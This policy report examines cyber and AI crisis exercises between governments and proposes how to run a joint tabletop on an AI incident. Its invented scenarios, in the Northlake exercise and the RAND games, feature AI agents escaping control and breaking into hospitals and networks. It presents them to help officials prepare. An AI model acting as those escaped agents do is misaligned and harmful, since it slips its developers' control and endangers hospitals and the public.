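| Locked Shields | More than 4,000 people from 41 countries, in 16 teams | 2 days | Protecting a fictional ally against about 8,000 attacks, with legal and media problems added |
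| Cyber Europe | About 5,000 people from governments, EU bodies and industry | 2 days | Following EU crisis procedures during an attack on railways and shipping |

Locked Shields puts people of several nationalities in one team, so they can find out how good their foreign colleagues are. The organisers also score the teams on how well they defend a simulated network, but the scores give little indication of how long a real warning would take to get from one government to another.

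Cyber Europe comes closest to testing that kind of warning. The 2026 edition was the first EU-wide test of the Cyber Blueprint, a 2025 plan that sets out who does what in a crisis. Players also had to follow the written procedure for requesting help from the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, a pool of private incident responders, according to ENISA's *Cyber Europe 2026*. If a request goes to the wrong office or omits something the responders need, the organisers can correct the procedure. An AI pilot could test and correct the procedure for requesting a developer's logs in the same way.

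An exercise of this size needs a lot of material. ENISA's *Cyber Europe 2024* reports around 28,000 injects for approximately 5,000 participants, or between five and six each. Unlike the G7, ENISA publishes after-action reports, but its report on the 2024 exercise draws some of its lessons from players' assessments of themselves. ENISA's *CE26 Player Guide* lists building trust among the goals for 2026. Self-assessment is a poor way to measure trust, because players who have just spent two hard days together are likely to say that they trust one another more.

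In June 2026, NATO held a smaller, three-day exercise in Bydgoszcz, Poland, simulating a crisis in a fictional state that combined cyberattacks with AI-generated disinformation. The defenders protected the critical systems in two of three scenarios, according to La Nouvelle Tribune, which cites an analysis by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank. The failure in the remaining scenario gives the organisers something to fix.

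Exercise planners disagree about whether to use AI in the exercises. Sewell said Cyber Coalition did not use it, and its planners have security and ethical concerns. Crossed Swords, an offensive cyber exercise that began in Tallinn in November, included AI agents (Kovacs, 2026, *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training*). Experienced teams have good reason to train against machines that act faster than people. In a first pilot between two governments, though, a live agent would add a risk of accidents and make it harder to tell whether people or software caused a delay.

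### Checking that foreign contacts answer

National computer emergency response teams in the Asia-Pacific region belong to a network called APCERT, which holds a drill every year. Organisers email each team pieces of an invented incident, such as a suspicious file or a complaint from a victim. The teams analyse the material from their own offices and write to whoever could take a malicious server offline, often a team in another country. Because these messages have to reach someone, the drill also tests whether the teams' contact details work.

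Around 25 teams from some 20 economies usually take part. They have included teams from mainland China, Taiwan (listed as Chinese Taipei), India, Japan and South Korea. Several of these governments are on bad terms, but taking part is politically easy because the simulated attacker is usually a criminal, nobody has to reveal a real weakness, and the people exchanging messages are engineers who deal with hacked computers every week. The United States and China also held a cyber tabletop exercise in 2016, but it involved policy officials as well and depended much more on relations between the two governments.

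Singapore has organised a similar drill since 2006 for members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), with teams from partners such as Australia, China, India, Japan and South Korea. The 2024 ASEAN drill was about AI-enabled attacks, and APCERT's 2025 drill combined ransomware with generative AI. In both scenarios, as in the planned G7 exercises, the attackers were people using AI. A team could handle either one well and still not know whom to call if a foreign developer lost control of an AI agent.

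Announcements of these drills list the teams and the theme but generally not the response times. A drill with 25 participants could therefore include one that answered in five minutes and another that took most of the day. The organisers have to follow the messages to run the exercise, so anyone planning an AI drill with an APCERT member should ask its team for the times.

Diplomats keep separate contact lists for cyber incidents. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose 57 participating states include Russia, Ukraine and the United States, agreed on its first cyber confidence-building measures in 2013. One asks each state to name a contact point, and OSCE staff regularly check whether the contacts respond. The United Nations opened a worldwide directory in May 2024, when about 90 of its 193 members had joined. States can list both a diplomatic and a technical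 contact, and UN staff test the entries every six months.

The two-contact format would suit AI incidents. But a state that has joined a directory has only supplied a name, and even a good response rate in the UN's tests would not establish that states will answer each other, because the test message comes from a neutral secretariat. A Russian official might answer the UN within minutes and ignore the same message from Ukraine. Two governments that want to know whether they can reach each other should use the directory to find the contact and then send their own test message.

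### Have exercises helped in a real incident?

It is hard to find a clear public example of a real attack in which officials used what they had practised in an exercise. Neither G7 announcement mentions one, and the reports on Cyber Coalition describe only the simulation.

The closest case is the WannaCry ransomware attack of May 2017. Three days after the malware began to spread, ENISA announced that European teams were using the EU's shared operating procedures in a real incident for the first time. National teams had rehearsed those procedures in ENISA's exercises for several years, so there is evidence that officials used what they had practised, which most exercise organisers don't have.

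It is much less clear that the procedures changed the outcome. The researcher had largely stopped the spread on the first evening by buying a domain name, well before the announcement. The procedures may have helped governments compare cases and give consistent advice, but ENISA had helped write them, so it was not an independent judge of their value.

In an earlier case, a request through a contact network led to both help and a dispute. In July 2009, floods of traffic disabled government and business websites in South Korea and the United States. South Korea's national team asked other APCERT members for assistance. Bkis, a Vietnamese member, said it had gained control of two of the attackers' servers and traced a master server to Britain. The British company involved said the traffic had come through a connection from Miami. Vietnam's own national response team then criticised Bkis for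 entering foreign computers without permission.

APCERT members were already drilling together by then, and the request produced a lead within days. But Bkis may have helped simply because it belonged to the network, rather than because of the drills. The drills had also evidently not settled what a helper was allowed to do. An AI team could easily repeat the mistake by probing a foreign server to check whether a rogue agent was still running there. The request in a practice alert should therefore also say which actions need further permission.

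Estonia's experience in 2007 is a reason not to give exercises too much credit. When attackers flooded the country's government, bank and news websites that spring, a group of internet engineers happened to be in Tallinn for a regional meeting. Network operators abroad knew some of them personally, so the engineers could vouch for the Estonian team and ask the operators to block the attacking machines. These contacts were valuable and predated the crisis, but they came from years of ordinary professional work rather than exercises.

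These cases make it plausible that existing contacts speed up a response. They do not isolate the effect of an exercise, because governments that join exercises also meet at conferences, exchange routine warnings and employ better-prepared people. The public record is probably missing some successes, since agencies rarely publish their incident logs and journalists rarely report routine communication that worked. At present, the case for AI drills rests more on the faults that exercises reliably expose than on proof that exercises have helped countries respond to real cyberattacks.

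### Faults that return

The first Cyber Europe exercise, in 2010, showed that about 55 per cent of the participating countries were not confident they could quickly identify the right contact in a real crisis, even with the directories they had. The countries also communicated in many different ways and were evenly divided on whether each should have one contact point or several.

Sixteen years later, coordination remains a problem. ENISA's 2026 report on EU cybersecurity found that the EU still lacks a common, complete and timely picture of a crisis, according to InfoCom's *ENISA* (2026). The EU scored 71.53 out of 100 on ENISA's overall index but 54.76 for its incident response teams, whose maturity varies widely between countries. Five months after some 5,000 people rehearsed the new crisis plan, ENISA's director, Juhan Lepassaar, cited recent cyber incidents in cooling systems as a reason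 for faster information and better coordination.

This does not mean that the exercises failed. Europe has built a permanent network of response teams since 2010, and the main difficulty seems to have shifted from finding a foreign colleague to combining what dozens of colleagues know. Attackers have also become faster, so a procedure that was good enough in 2018 may now be too slow. Still, officials have had many chances to learn that information arrives late, and a 2027 exercise that only confirmed this would not be worth another two days of 5,000 people's time.

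Problems found in exercises often recur because nobody finishes fixing them. The United States ran its first Cyber Storm exercise in February 2006 with Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and the Department of Homeland Security drew up 66 activities to address the lessons. In September 2008, six months after the second Cyber Storm, the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, reported that the department had completed 42 of the 66 activities. Some of the others had no completion date. The office warned that later exercises could repeat the lessons of the first.

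The auditors' report is unusually good evidence because they had not organised the exercise and could count what remained undone. It is also a reason to keep an AI pilot small. Two governments that find six faults can probably fix them all before the next drill, while a department with 66 tasks will be tempted to start planning the next exercise before it finishes them.

Large exercises can also coincide with real emergencies. The EU held its crisis exercise Integrated Resolve from 16 to 20 November 2026, during a wave of real attacks that hit the European Commission's staff management systems and refrigeration at supermarket chains, according to Ta Nea's *Ισχυρή ελληνική παρουσία στην ευρωπαϊκή άσκηση «EU IR 26 (PACE)»* (2026). Greece's team alone drew on 12 ministries, the military, the intelligence service and the national cybersecurity authority. Some of those people would also have been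 needed if a real attack had reached Greece that week. A government can easily postpone a notification drill, but it will hesitate to cancel an exercise that took a year to arrange. Organisers of a large exercise should agree beforehand which specialists will stay out of it to handle real incidents.

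## Running a joint tabletop exercise on an AI incident

A joint tabletop exercise lets governments practise deciding what to do after a warning has reached the right people. Research institutes and government agencies have run many tabletop exercises on AI, but in most of the published ones, all the players represent a single government. These exercises are useful for learning what officials find difficult, but they reveal little about how two governments would deal with each other.

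### What earlier AI exercises found

The most relevant results, which RAND published in July 2026, come from three exercises for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND's European branch ran them with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. In each country, 15 to 20 officials played members of the cabinet. In the first of two turns, criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional advanced model that the government had funded, for large-scale cyberattacks. The second turn introduced a rival model that anyone could download, with the same abilities and few safeguards, so pressure on FlowGPT's developer could no longer solve the problem.

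The players lost time debating whether the incident was a national crisis. They also couldn't judge independently how dangerous the model was, so they depended on what the developer chose to tell them. Acting against the company was awkward because it meant admitting that the government had backed a dangerous product.

All three exercises were national, with no foreign government taking part. The players discussed whether to share intelligence only with trusted allies or more widely, even with possible adversaries, and they found international negotiations too slow for the crisis. But a team in Berlin could decide to consult the French government without finding out whether it would answer or what it would want in return.

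RAND has run many more games on a platform called Infinite Potential, which explores crises caused by advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that could do most intellectual work as well as people. One RAND report draws on 26 games played between June 2025 and February 2026, which used five scenarios, including Cyber Surprise and two about energy, one in Europe and one on the Korean Peninsula. A second RAND report covers 17 games held or set in Europe between October 2025 and February 2026. The two sets may overlap, so adding the totals could count some games twice.

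*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four of the platform's earlier games in detail. The players acted as the US president's senior security advisers. In the first turn, they faced a cyberattack of unknown origin that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the story, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried it out.

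The players considered the attack an act of war if China was responsible, but wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks if the culprit was a rogue agent. They could hardly prepare for a conflict over Taiwan and ask Beijing for close cooperation at the same time. In all four games, players said it would help to have a back channel to China on rogue AI before a crisis.

That is useful evidence of what informed people want when a crisis surprises them. It is weaker evidence of how existing procedures perform, because the format requires no preparation and only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials. The others were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, which covers a later set of seven games, also found that attribution was slow and coordination with allies underdeveloped. This agreement lends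 the findings some support, but both sets of games used the same two-hour format and drew some players from RAND's staff.

Two American exercises in 2024 came closer to testing a procedure. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held the first on 13 June at a Microsoft office in Virginia. It lasted four hours and involved more than 50 specialists from the US government, foreign governments and companies including OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). It was meant to help write a playbook for handling AI security incidents together, which CISA expected to publish by the end of the year, according to HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise*.

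According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the second exercise tested a draft of the playbook with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators. CISA published the finished version in January 2025, a few weeks late. Using one exercise to prepare a document and the next to test it is a good model for a pilot, because the organisers know from the start how they will use the results.

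But the playbook is voluntary, and it relies partly on a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats. By March 2026, Congress had let that law lapse twice in five months, according to CNAS's *America’s AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026). A later extension ran only to 30 September 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*). A company lawyer who let staff follow the playbook in an exercise might well tell them to wait during a lapse.

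### Choosing one or two objectives

The British Cabinet Office's *Exercising Best Practice Guidance* (2024) says the most important question for organisers is "what is the exercise for?" Hurley reports in the trade publication IT Brew that Howard Foard, who directs exercises at the technology company Booz Allen, asks his clients much the same question before he agrees on a scenario. The question is harder for two governments because they may want different things. One may want to learn how the other controls its AI companies, while the other may mainly want a good working relationship.

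A half-day leaves room for one or two objectives. A good one is "Find out who in each government can approve sharing a developer's confidential data, and what they would need to know first", because the organisers can check at the end whether they have two names and a list of conditions. "Improve cooperation on AI incidents" is too vague, since almost any friendly meeting would achieve it.

Organisers should write down the objectives before choosing a scenario. Otherwise, they may pick a dramatic scenario, such as one involving a power grid, and then spend two months looking for something it could test. Each exercise should have no more than two objectives. If a third seems essential, organisers can hold another exercise for it.

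### Finding a scenario both sides can discuss

A first exercise is easiest when both teams face the same threat, such as an agent that has escaped from a test or criminals misusing a model. Both teams want to stop the damage, so they can concentrate on how to do it. The G7's planned exercises on AI-driven cyberattacks take this approach.

A scenario in which one government suspects the other is more revealing but a poor choice for a first exercise. Officials accused of an attack will defend their country even when the attack is fictional. They may also wonder whether the organisers are testing how they would respond to a real accusation. Teams that already work well together could try a milder version, in which early evidence wrongly points to a contractor in one country.

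A scenario built on a shared threat still needs some conflict of interest, or the players will agree too easily. The simplest way to create one is to put the developer in one country and most of the harm in the other. The developer's government will worry about secrets, jobs and its own reputation, while the other government will want information quickly. A joint exercise therefore adds a second set of national interests to those of the developer and its government. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, found that aligning corporate and national interests was already a recurring difficulty in 43 games they had overseen.

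The scenario only has to be credible enough that players don't argue with it. One non-playing specialist from each country should check the technical details beforehand. Organisers can also adapt the exercise scenarios that CISA has put online. CISA kept the incident secret when it ran the first exercise, which suggests that a scenario can become less sensitive once the exercise is over.

### Players and rooms

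Ministers and technical staff need different exercises. Technical staff can work through details, such as whether two sets of logs show the same agent. Ministers need just enough detail to make a decision, and they rarely have half a day to spare. An exercise that mixes the two groups often becomes a briefing by the specialists.

The best players for a pilot are probably the officials who would advise a minister and one or two members of the national technical team. They know the procedures and can say what a minister would ask. If a decision belongs to the minister, the team should say so and write the two-line request it would send. A senior official could agree to be available by telephone for 20 minutes to answer the request.

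The Cabinet Office suggests five to eight people in each group. Two teams of seven, with a facilitator, two controllers, two note-takers and someone to play the AI company, make 20 people. Each team needs a lawyer and someone from the office that receives alerts. It should also include at least one person who will still be in the same job in a year.

Where the players sit affects what the exercise can show. People get to know each other quickly in one room. Playing from separate capitals is more realistic, because a confused official can't ask across the table, but it is much harder to run. During the NATO-Ukraine exercise in Bydgoszcz in June 2026, some players were in Poland and others joined from their home countries. They struggled to coordinate their responses across time zones, according to FDD's *AI Is Outpacing NATO's Hybrid Defense Playbook* (2026). That finding was useful for an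 alliance with years of practice, but in a first pilot it would be difficult to tell whether a late answer came from a policy disagreement or a bad video connection.

Two rooms in the same building are a good compromise. The teams can communicate only by written message or booked call, except when they meet for coffee and the debrief. If travel is too expensive, the governments could each run the same scenario at home, as the three European countries did, and then compare decisions. That shows where they differ but not how they would settle the difference.

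### Deciding what each side knows

Everyone in a national exercise can work from the same briefing, but the teams in a joint exercise should get different information, because in a real incident each government will know things that the other does not. *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), published by the Institute for Security and Technology, describes an April 2025 workshop in Washington where players had to act on ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company. Some played US agencies and others played foreign governments such as China's. People playing another country have to guess how its officials would behave, whereas in a joint exercise those officials can respond themselves.

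The controllers should keep a single sheet that lists every important fact, who receives it and when. At least one question in the scenario should require the teams to combine what they know. Afterwards, the controllers can check whether each fact reached the other room, how long it took and whether it arrived intact. These checks give them better evidence to report than an impression that communication was good.

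Each inject should force a decision that the planners can name in one line. If they can't name the decision, they should cut the inject. Players can hear that "media interest is growing" without doing anything, but they have to act if they learn that a newspaper will publish in 30 minutes and wants to know when the government found out. Betsy Soehren Jones, who runs exercises for energy companies, sometimes announces that the chief information officer is stuck in a lift. That works well if the objective is to find out who takes over, but is otherwise a distraction.

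### Including or simulating the AI company

The AI developer will probably hold the best evidence, so someone in the exercise has to represent it. Its own employees know which logs exist, how long they take to retrieve and what breaks when a service goes offline. Some developers already have staff with relevant practice. OpenAI says its teams discuss a range of possible crises in preparedness exercises, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*.

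If an AI company's employees play their own company in the exercise, officials may not speak freely in front of them about forcing the company to suspend a product. The employees also have reasons to make their company look cooperative. Having a controller play the company from a script avoids both problems, although the script may make the company far more helpful or obstructive than a real one.

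Whether to involve a real developer should depend on the exercise's objective. An exercise on obtaining logs needs people who handle logs. An exercise to test whether two governments can agree can use a fictional company, played by a former employee of a developer or an independent specialist. In that case, the organisers should ask a real developer beforehand how long the main steps would take and put those times in the script. The role player also needs private instructions, such as "do not mention the earlier warning unless somebody asks".

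### Protecting secrets

Two governments can discuss a fictional model and network without revealing much about their own systems. The Cabinet Office notes that a security classification set too high can limit attendance, while one set too low can hinder discussion. For a pilot, it is usually better to keep the material unclassified and write a scenario that participants can work through without secret information. Limiting the exercise to people with high clearances could easily exclude the AI specialists.

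Players could still reveal something real by accident. An official who says "we couldn't detect that" about an invented attack may disclose a real weakness. Each government should have a security officer read the injects in advance, and players should be able to answer "we would handle that nationally" without giving a reason. The note-takers record each use of this answer, because a team that gives it at every turn has shown that the two governments can't yet discuss the subject.

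The teams should also agree that nobody will quote a player by name outside the room. If they use shared software, its accounts should give access only to the exercise material and expire when the exercise ends. Eurasia Review recommends limiting access by time and purpose in military exercises that use AI tools, so that permission granted for a fictional crisis cannot affect a real system.

### A half-day example

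This example continues the scenario from the notification drill, in which an agent from Northlake, in Country A, entered the server of a hospital software supplier in Country B. It begins the next morning. The exercise is meant to find out what A can share about a company's model and whether the governments can agree to ask the company to suspend a service.

| Time | Who receives it | New information | Decision it tests |
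|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Everyone | Rules, roles and the story so far | None |
| 09:15 | B | The agent altered an update that 40 hospitals have installed. Nothing has failed. Removing it would close their booking systems for a day | Does B tell the hospitals to remove the update before anyone knows what it does? |
| 09:45 | A | Northlake sends a confidential file with the network addresses the agent used, a description of how it finds passwords, and unpublished test results for the model | Which details does A share, with whom, and who approves it? |
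| 09:45 | B | Analysts cannot recognise the agent's traces without knowing how it behaves | What exactly does B ask for? |
| 10:25 | Everyone | Break | None |
| 10:40 | Both | A bank in A and a clinic in B report break-ins through Northlake's public AI assistant, which runs on a related model. An ambulance service in B also depends on the assistant | Do the governments ask Northlake to suspend the assistant, and do they ask together? |
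| 10:40 | A only | The owner of the account behind the break-ins reported it stolen last week | Does A tell B? |
| 10:40 | B only | The activity has stopped for eight hours every night, as if a person were asleep | Does B tell A? |
| 11:25 | Both | A newspaper in B will report that A knew about the escaped agent a day before it warned B | Do the governments give the press the same account? |
| 11:25 | A only | The story is half right. Northlake's night staff saw a warning sign a day early but did not tell the government | Does A explain this to B before publication? |
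| 11:50 | Both | Police arrest a man who used the stolen account. He has no connection with the escaped agent | Who corrects what the governments have told the company and the public? |
| 12:10 | Everyone | Players write down their own observations | None |
| 12:20 | Everyone | Debrief until 13:00 | None |

The teams have 160 minutes to play five rounds of decisions. That is more time than they would have in a real crisis, but too little to postpone every decision. The facilitator announces each jump in the scenario's timeline so that teams don't lose time working out what day it is.

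At 09:45, A's team can share nothing, the whole file or part of it. B needs the network addresses and probably a description of the agent's behaviour. It needs the unpublished test results much less, and they might reveal what else the model can do. A sensible team would decide on each of the three separately, but the organisers should care more about how it decides. If someone says "of course we'd share the addresses", the facilitator asks who would sign the permission and whether Northlake's consent is necessary. Two lawyers from the same government may well give different answers, and it is much better to discover that in an exercise than in a real crisis.

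The decision about the assistant is designed to be uncomfortable for both sides. A may hesitate to damage its own company. B has reason to want the service offline, but also reason to keep it running because of the ambulances. Someone should ask what happens if Northlake refuses. In many countries, nobody in the room will know whether the government could compel the company to comply.

The two private facts at 10:40 together suggest that a human criminal was behind the second set of break-ins. If the teams share them, they can ask Northlake to close one account instead of the whole service. If they don't, they learn what they missed from the arrest at 11:50. The controllers record when the teams share each fact, if they do.

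The events in the timetable happen regardless of what the players chose earlier. The newspaper calls whether or not A has shared the file, and the police arrest the man whether or not the assistant is offline. Such a timetable takes some care to write, but it means the facilitator doesn't have to push the teams towards a particular answer.

### How the exercise can go wrong

Players may resolve a scenario earlier than planned. At 10:40, A's team might announce that Northlake has shut down every system it owns, leaving both governments with nothing to decide for the rest of the morning. Riecker, in *Build a Smart Exercise and Respond to the Unexpected*, advises planners to anticipate how players may respond and to prepare contingency injects. Planners could then send an inject reporting that hospitals in B can't reach Northlake's engineers because the shutdown also closed the company's support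 system. This follows from the players' decision and gives them a new problem. If planners instead announced that the shutdown had failed for no apparent reason, they would only teach players that their choices don't matter.

Players may also defend positions instead of solving the problem. A diplomat who has argued for years that companies should report voluntarily will be uncomfortable learning, in front of foreign officials, that Northlake didn't report. Keeping superiors and press officers out of the room helps. The facilitator can also replace "would you share this?" with "what would stop you from sharing this?", which lets officials describe an obstacle without endorsing it. If that fails, the teams can swap sides for ten minutes, and A's officials can write the request they would send if the hospitals were theirs.

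Invented governments would reduce this defensiveness further, but the players would then be discussing invented powers and laws. A pilot needs to establish who can sign the permission, so it should use the real institutions and keep the company fictional.

Facilitators with a timetable to keep and 20 busy people watching may be tempted to prompt a stuck team with "so perhaps you'd send the addresses?" If they do, the after-action report records a decision that nobody made. The Cabinet Office warns that managing events too closely can stifle learning, though it accepts that controllers sometimes have to intervene. A workable rule is that the facilitator may explain a fact, call time or stop an argument about realism, but may not suggest an answer. If a team has not decided after 40 minutes, the note-taker writes "no decision", which may be the most valuable line in a pilot's notes, and the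 exercise continues as if the government had done nothing.

The opposite problem is an exercise that is enjoyable but not useful. Brian Donohue, a security researcher, told Hurley that people without a clear plan end up "playing infosec Dungeons and Dragons". A dramatic AI makes this more likely, because players may spend the morning discussing whether Northlake's agent is conscious instead of finding out who signs the permission.

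### The debrief and the after-action report

Players should write for ten minutes before anyone speaks. Otherwise the most senior person gives a view and everyone else adjusts to it. Each player answers the same three questions: which decision took longest, what information they lacked, and what they wish they had arranged a month earlier. The last question is adapted from the Infinite Potential games, some of which end with a question about what could have been done before the crisis.

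The teams then compare answers in one room, and the controllers reveal who knew what. A's officials may learn that B waited 30 minutes for a file they had assumed B didn't need. The discussion should stay on what people knew at the time, because after the arrest participants are likely to believe they had suspected a human criminal all along.

A written account should follow within about two weeks, while people can still correct it from memory. A few pages are enough to cover the objectives, a timeline of the decisions, which facts passed between the rooms and which did not, and the faults. The account should also list what was artificial about the exercise. If two governments agreed on a request to Northlake in 45 minutes, for example, readers who weren't there need to be told that all the necessary people were already sitting together.

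Each government may want a private annex about its own weaknesses, which is reasonable as long as the shared report still includes the faults that affect the other government. For example, if one government can't send confidential data without a minister's approval, the other needs to know, even if the disclosure is embarrassing.

The most common failure comes after the report is finished, when no particular person is responsible for acting on a recommendation. "Improve information sharing with partners", for example, can circulate for years. A usable version would require the legal adviser at A's AI institute to draft, by 1 March, a standing permission to send network addresses and descriptions of an agent's behaviour to B's technical team, and the institute's director to sign or reject it by 1 April. One named person on each side should be responsible for fixing faults in the link between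 the governments, since neither government can instruct the other's staff.

Those people also need to answer to someone senior. The British government's *Lessons Management Best Practice Guidance* describes visible senior leadership and top-down accountability as vital for lasting improvements. In a joint exercise, one director from each government should approve the objectives at the start and sign the report at the end. A director who has promised a foreign counterpart a standing permission by a set date will find it harder to drop the commitment if the deadline passes.

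## Exercises between rival governments

Most leading AI developers are American or Chinese, so the two governments most likely to hold evidence about a serious AI incident are rivals. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for warning each other, but neither has announced plans to practise using it. Rival governments have held joint exercises before, sometimes successfully, and their experience gives some idea of which kinds would survive the next dispute.

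### The agreement of September 2026

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, as Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). He left chip export controls out of the proposal. The two governments had an agreement five days later, at the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit.

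The American version, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), covers the subject in three sentences. They establish a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, promise the next exchange "by November 2026", and commit both countries to a communication channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese version, the seventh item in Xinhua's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), also has three sentences and makes the same commitments, but it uses the ordinary Chinese term for AI and places the next round in November.

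President Trump prefers to call AI "SI", short for "super intelligence", and China's foreign ministry has said that it respects the American wording. Even so, a duty officer who took "super intelligence" literally might decide that a rogue agent in a hospital's booking system did not count as an SI incident. Any joint form should therefore state in its first line that the two terms mean the same thing.

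Neither text specifies which incidents would trigger a warning, who would operate the channel or how quickly the other side must answer. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted the missing triggers the day after the summit. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that in mid-November there was still no public information on who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

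Bessent has since said more about the purpose than the procedure. In a speech reported in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he said that either side should be able to warn the other promptly and that he expected the two to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, he has mentioned uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups as possible topics.

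People close to the Chinese negotiators seem to see the same gaps. World Journal's *中美11月將針對AI對話 央視旗下媒體提出3方向* reports that they told Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, that the two sides should agree on what counts as a major risk and which model behaviours amount to a serious loss of control. They also wanted rules on which incidents to report, how soon and with what information. American officials could want much of the same, which is encouraging.

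It is unclear whether the November round took place. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话,下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, still described it as due that month. By 5 December, neither government appeared to have confirmed that it happened, and no public information showed that the two sides had settled the triggers, operators or response times.

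Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November. Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI, but according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included this. Even in writing, the agreement would not help a duty officer decide whether to send an alert.

### Why the last dialogue stopped

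An earlier AI dialogue between the United States and China had only one formal meeting, in Geneva in May 2024. Four attendees told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the delegations were mismatched, as the United States sent technical experts led by a White House adviser and a State Department official, while China sent political and foreign policy officials.

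Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the relationship, much as it had used climate talks, while Washington saw them as specialised risk management. If a reply took six hours in an exercise, an American team might therefore count the drill as a failure, while a Chinese team might count it as a success because it took place at all.

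Later in 2024, the two presidents affirmed in Lima that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel did not continue under the next US administration. Asia Society attributes this mainly to how the channel was staffed.

The new dialogue has more senior leaders. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent run it under the two countries' trade consultations, and they held a first session during the September talks, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. They can get decisions from their presidents, which technical directors can't. But the arrangement ties AI to trade, and at the same summit the governments extended their trade truce by only two months, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). If the next tariff dispute stops the trade talks, it could easily stop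 an AI exercise too.

### Calls that went unanswered

The United States and China have had a direct line between their presidents since 1998 and one between their defence ministries since 2008. American officials have repeatedly failed to get a conversation with their Chinese counterparts even when the lines were working.

| Crisis | Who called | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May 1999: US aircraft bomb China's embassy in Belgrade | President Bill Clinton | President Jiang Zemin took the call about a week later |
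| April 2001: a US surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collide near Hainan | American diplomats and commanders | Chinese officials did not answer for hours; China held the 24 crew members for 11 days |
| August 2022: Nancy Pelosi, speaker of the US House of Representatives, visits Taiwan | The US defence secretary and the top US general | Their Chinese counterparts did not return the calls, according to press reports; Beijing cancelled three sets of military talks |
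| February 2023: the US shoots down a Chinese balloon | The US defence secretary | China declined the call |

There are two possible reasons why Chinese officials have not answered American crisis calls. The people who heard the telephone may not have had permission to speak. A Chinese officer who says the wrong thing to an American general takes a serious personal risk, and senior leaders may want to agree on a position before anyone talks. This explanation fits the first hours of the 2001 crisis fairly well. Alternatively, leaders may have refused on purpose. In 2023 China's defence ministry said openly that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. Some Chinese analysts have also argued that crisis lines encourage American ships and aircraft to take more risks near China.

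A drill can help with the first problem by checking that duty officers have permission to send a pre-approved acknowledgement and that they send it. Between rivals, the acknowledgement should express no position. Practice will not prevent silence that is meant as a signal, and a government that receives no answer will still have to guess the reason. Regular drills make the guess a little easier, because an office that has acknowledged eight practice alerts in a row and then ignores a real one has probably been ordered not to reply.

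### The talks that came back

The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA), which the two defence ministries signed in January 1998, has held up better than the hotlines. Under it, officers meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air, go through past encounters between ships or aircraft, and argue about who broke which rule. The agreement did not help during the Hainan crisis, but the two sides held a special MMCA meeting about the collision that September. In 2014 they agreed on written rules for encounters, and they could review at MMCA meetings how crews followed those rules.

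The talks have lasted, but with interruptions. The Chinese delegation did not appear for a meeting in December 2020 after a dispute about the agenda, and Beijing suspended the talks after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022. They resumed in April 2024 and continued into 2025 under a new American president.

The MMCA probably lasts because it requires so little of either side. Nobody needs an answer within the hour, and the officers discuss events that both navies already know about. This also limits what the meetings can achieve, since officers who understand each other's rules may still have orders to fly close. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of US aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. Beijing had suspended the talks for part of that period, so the figure doesn't show that the meetings are useless.

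A similar review could be done for AI. Experts told VOA that a first exchange about recent incidents and safety practices would be enough to show that both governments were serious. The governments could start with the break-in at Hugging Face, since much of the evidence is already public. Before comparing answers, each team would write down when it would have warned the other and on what evidence. Neither side would have to reveal new secrets, and the meeting would be just as useful if it took place a month late.

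### The cyber tabletop of 2016

The closest precedent for an AI exercise between the United States and China is one they held on cybercrime. On 25 September 2015, presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. They also set up a ministerial dialogue and promised a hotline for problems that arose when one side asked the other for help with a case.

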